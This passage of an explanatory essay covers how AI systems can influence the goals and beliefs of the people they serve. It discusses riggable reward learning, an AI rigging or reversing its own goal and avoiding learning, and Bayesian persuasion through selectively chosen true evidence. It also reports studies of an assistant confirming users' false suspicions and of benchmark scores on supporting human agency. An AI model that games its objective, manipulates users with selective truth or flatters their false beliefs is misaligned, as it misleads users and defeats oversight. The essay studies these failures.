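P(goal | what the AI has done and seen) = sum over possible worlds of P(goal | world) × P(world | what the AI has done and seen).

The process is *unriggable* if the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the AI could end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

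In one example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor and decides which by asking one parent. Being a banker scores 10 under the banker's goal, and being a doctor scores 1 under the doctor's goal, so a child who only wants a high score would rather end up with the banker's goal.

| What the parents would answer | Type of process |
|---|---|
| They agree, and are equally likely to say banker or doctor | Uninfluenceable |
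| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable |

In the first row, it doesn't matter which parent the child asks. In the third, the child picks a career by picking a parent, so asking isn't really learning. In the second, each parent has a 50% chance of saying banker, so the child can't favour either career by choosing whom to ask. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the answer.

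That remaining influence can do serious damage. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse its goal. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the AI will choose the reversal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

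Riggable processes can lead an AI to act against every goal it might have. If asking the mother lost the child 1 point whichever career was right, the child would still ask her, for a score of 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 1. An AI may also avoid learning. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' simulations, the AI knew that both parents would say doctor. But until it asked one of them, its learning process treated the two careers as equally likely to be right. It therefore went straight for the banker's money without asking and gave itself a score of 4.9. By the doctor's goal, it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9.

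Their remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the AI. If people tell an AI to maximise whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. If they tell it to maximise the goal that *would have been* in the envelope had they never switched it on, writing a new one achieves nothing. In the woman's case, the AI would aim at the designs she would have wanted without it, so it would gain nothing from making her want design 5.

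This is close to Carroll and colleagues' natural shifts objective and has the same weaknesses. It removes the AI's reason to change its own target but allows changes that help it hit the target, as with Derek. If the AI taught the woman about joinery and she came to prefer a better design, it would keep serving the preferences she would have had without the lessons. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. When people can correct an AI's idea of what they want, the AI can influence their corrections.

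### Persuasion with true evidence

An AI can also change what a person does by changing what she believes, even without lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge, who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He chooses what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must by law report the full result honestly.

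With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With one that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that works like this:

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant is guilty | 100% | 0% |
| Defendant is innocent | 3/7 (about 43%) | 4/7 (about 57%) |

Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones get a result that points to guilt. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she knows that a defendant with this result has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

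If she updates rationally, her beliefs must average 30%, and they do, since 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. But the prosecutor can choose how they are spread around that average. He raises her belief just enough for her to convict, as often as he can, and balances this with cases in which she is certain of innocence. He loses nothing in those cases because she would have acquitted anyway.

The judge gets no benefit from the prosecutor's investigation. Without it, she acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. With it, out of 100 defendants, she is right about the 30 who are guilty and the 40 innocent ones she acquits, which is again 70%. A measure that compares how well she does with and without the prosecutor would therefore show no change. Her guaranteed value doesn't fall either, since she could always ignore the result and acquit. But by Dahl's measure, the prosecutor's power over her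 is 0.6, because he has raised the probability of a conviction from 0 to 0.6. She also does worse than she would with an investigation that revealed the truth, which would make her right 100% of the time instead of 70%.

An AI that advises the woman could do the same. Suppose its goal is for her to make design 5, which she will do if she thinks the design is at least 50% likely to suit her customer. If she starts at 30%, the AI can get her to make that design 60% of the time by choosing which questions to look into and reporting the answers truthfully, so a rule against false statements would not stop it.

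The judge's protection depends on knowing how the AI chose its questions. If she mistook a test that always points to guilt for a perfect one, she would convict everybody and be right only 30% of the time. People who use an AI adviser are more likely to resemble this mistaken judge than Kamenica and Gentzkow's, because they rarely know what the adviser decided not to check.

### Evidence from deployed assistants

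*Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for influence of this kind in real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
2. her value judgements are not authentically her own, or
3. her actions don't fit her values.

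This definition concerns what happens to someone within her circumstances rather than how many options she has, so a prisoner can be empowered and a millionaire disempowered. It therefore covers the Changed wants case, but it requires judging which values are authentically hers. Conversations seldom reveal that, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, an AI that tells a user whether her partner is a good person creates the potential for its values to replace hers, even if they don't.

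The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential to distort value judgements and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. These rates are low, but in a product with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 a day.

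The rates varied greatly by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

Lukes's picture of a powerful party instilling desires in others doesn't fit these conversations very well. The AI distorted people's view of reality more often by agreeing with what they already suspected than by making things up. In one pattern, users who feared that someone was following them described everyday coincidences, and the AI told them each one was proof. Users also asked for moral verdicts on their partners and relatives, and seldom argued with the answers. An assistant with no aim of its own can have a large influence on what people believe and value, because they ask it to confirm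 their suspicions and make moral judgments for them.

The study found signs that some of this potential had turned into harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and most still held the beliefs. In 0.018%, they had acted in ways that seemed not to fit their values. Some had sent messages that the AI wrote for them and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since many people who regret following advice never go back to say so. The rates are rough even for Claude, the only assistant studied, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and used imperfect classifiers.

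In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average, for all three types. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where people showed signs of having acted against their values, often because they already regretted it. This suggests that user approval is a poor test of whether a conversation has misled someone, since people who have accepted a false belief have no reason to rate the conversation poorly. The ratings don't show that users preferred disempowering replies to better ones, because they weren't shown any alternatives.

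This matters because developers use such preferences in training. The researchers tested a *preference model*, a system that scores replies during training. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring replies neither greatly reduced nor greatly increased the share of disempowering ones. Training the model to score helpful, honest and harmless replies highly was not enough to discourage disempowerment.

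Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested assistants from several companies on six behaviours that they consider supportive of human agency. Each behaviour has 500 test messages, which a language model wrote in the role of a user. Another language model scored the replies by deducting points for specific faults. The averages for 25 models were:

| Behaviour | What the user's message contains | Average score |
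|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | A choice between ordinary benefits, such as money, and an odd personal value, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | A long passage with one false claim in it | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | A request to make a major life decision, which the user will act on | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | A request for help with a problem without being told the answer | 33.5% |
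| Maintain social boundaries | A proposal that the AI become, say, the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | A request that leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

No company's models did well on everything. Anthropic's models scored highest overall and were best at leaving important decisions to the user (59.5%), but they were worst at avoiding value manipulation (25.1%). They tended to steer users away from odd values and towards ordinary benefits. xAI's models showed nearly the opposite pattern, scoring 52.0% on avoiding value manipulation and 17.8% on leaving decisions to the user.

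These two behaviours rest on different ideas of how to respect someone's wants. A model does well on the first by accepting the user's current wants, and on the second by refusing one of them, the wish to have someone else decide, in order to protect the user's control over their own life. An assistant that simply follows instructions will tend to pass the first test and fail the second.

Newer models were sometimes worse. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% for maintaining social boundaries, while its later Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. But the newest models in the test asked clarifying questions much more often than most older ones. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

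The benchmark also measures single replies, not how assistants affect the people who use them. The messages about odd values are artificial, because Sturgeon and colleagues wanted to avoid political and moral disputes in which a model might have other reasons to push back. Some of the scoring is debatable, since people who want an AI companion may see a refusal as a failure to respect their wishes. When 468 people scored a sample of the replies, they agreed with one another less than the scoring model agreed with their average.
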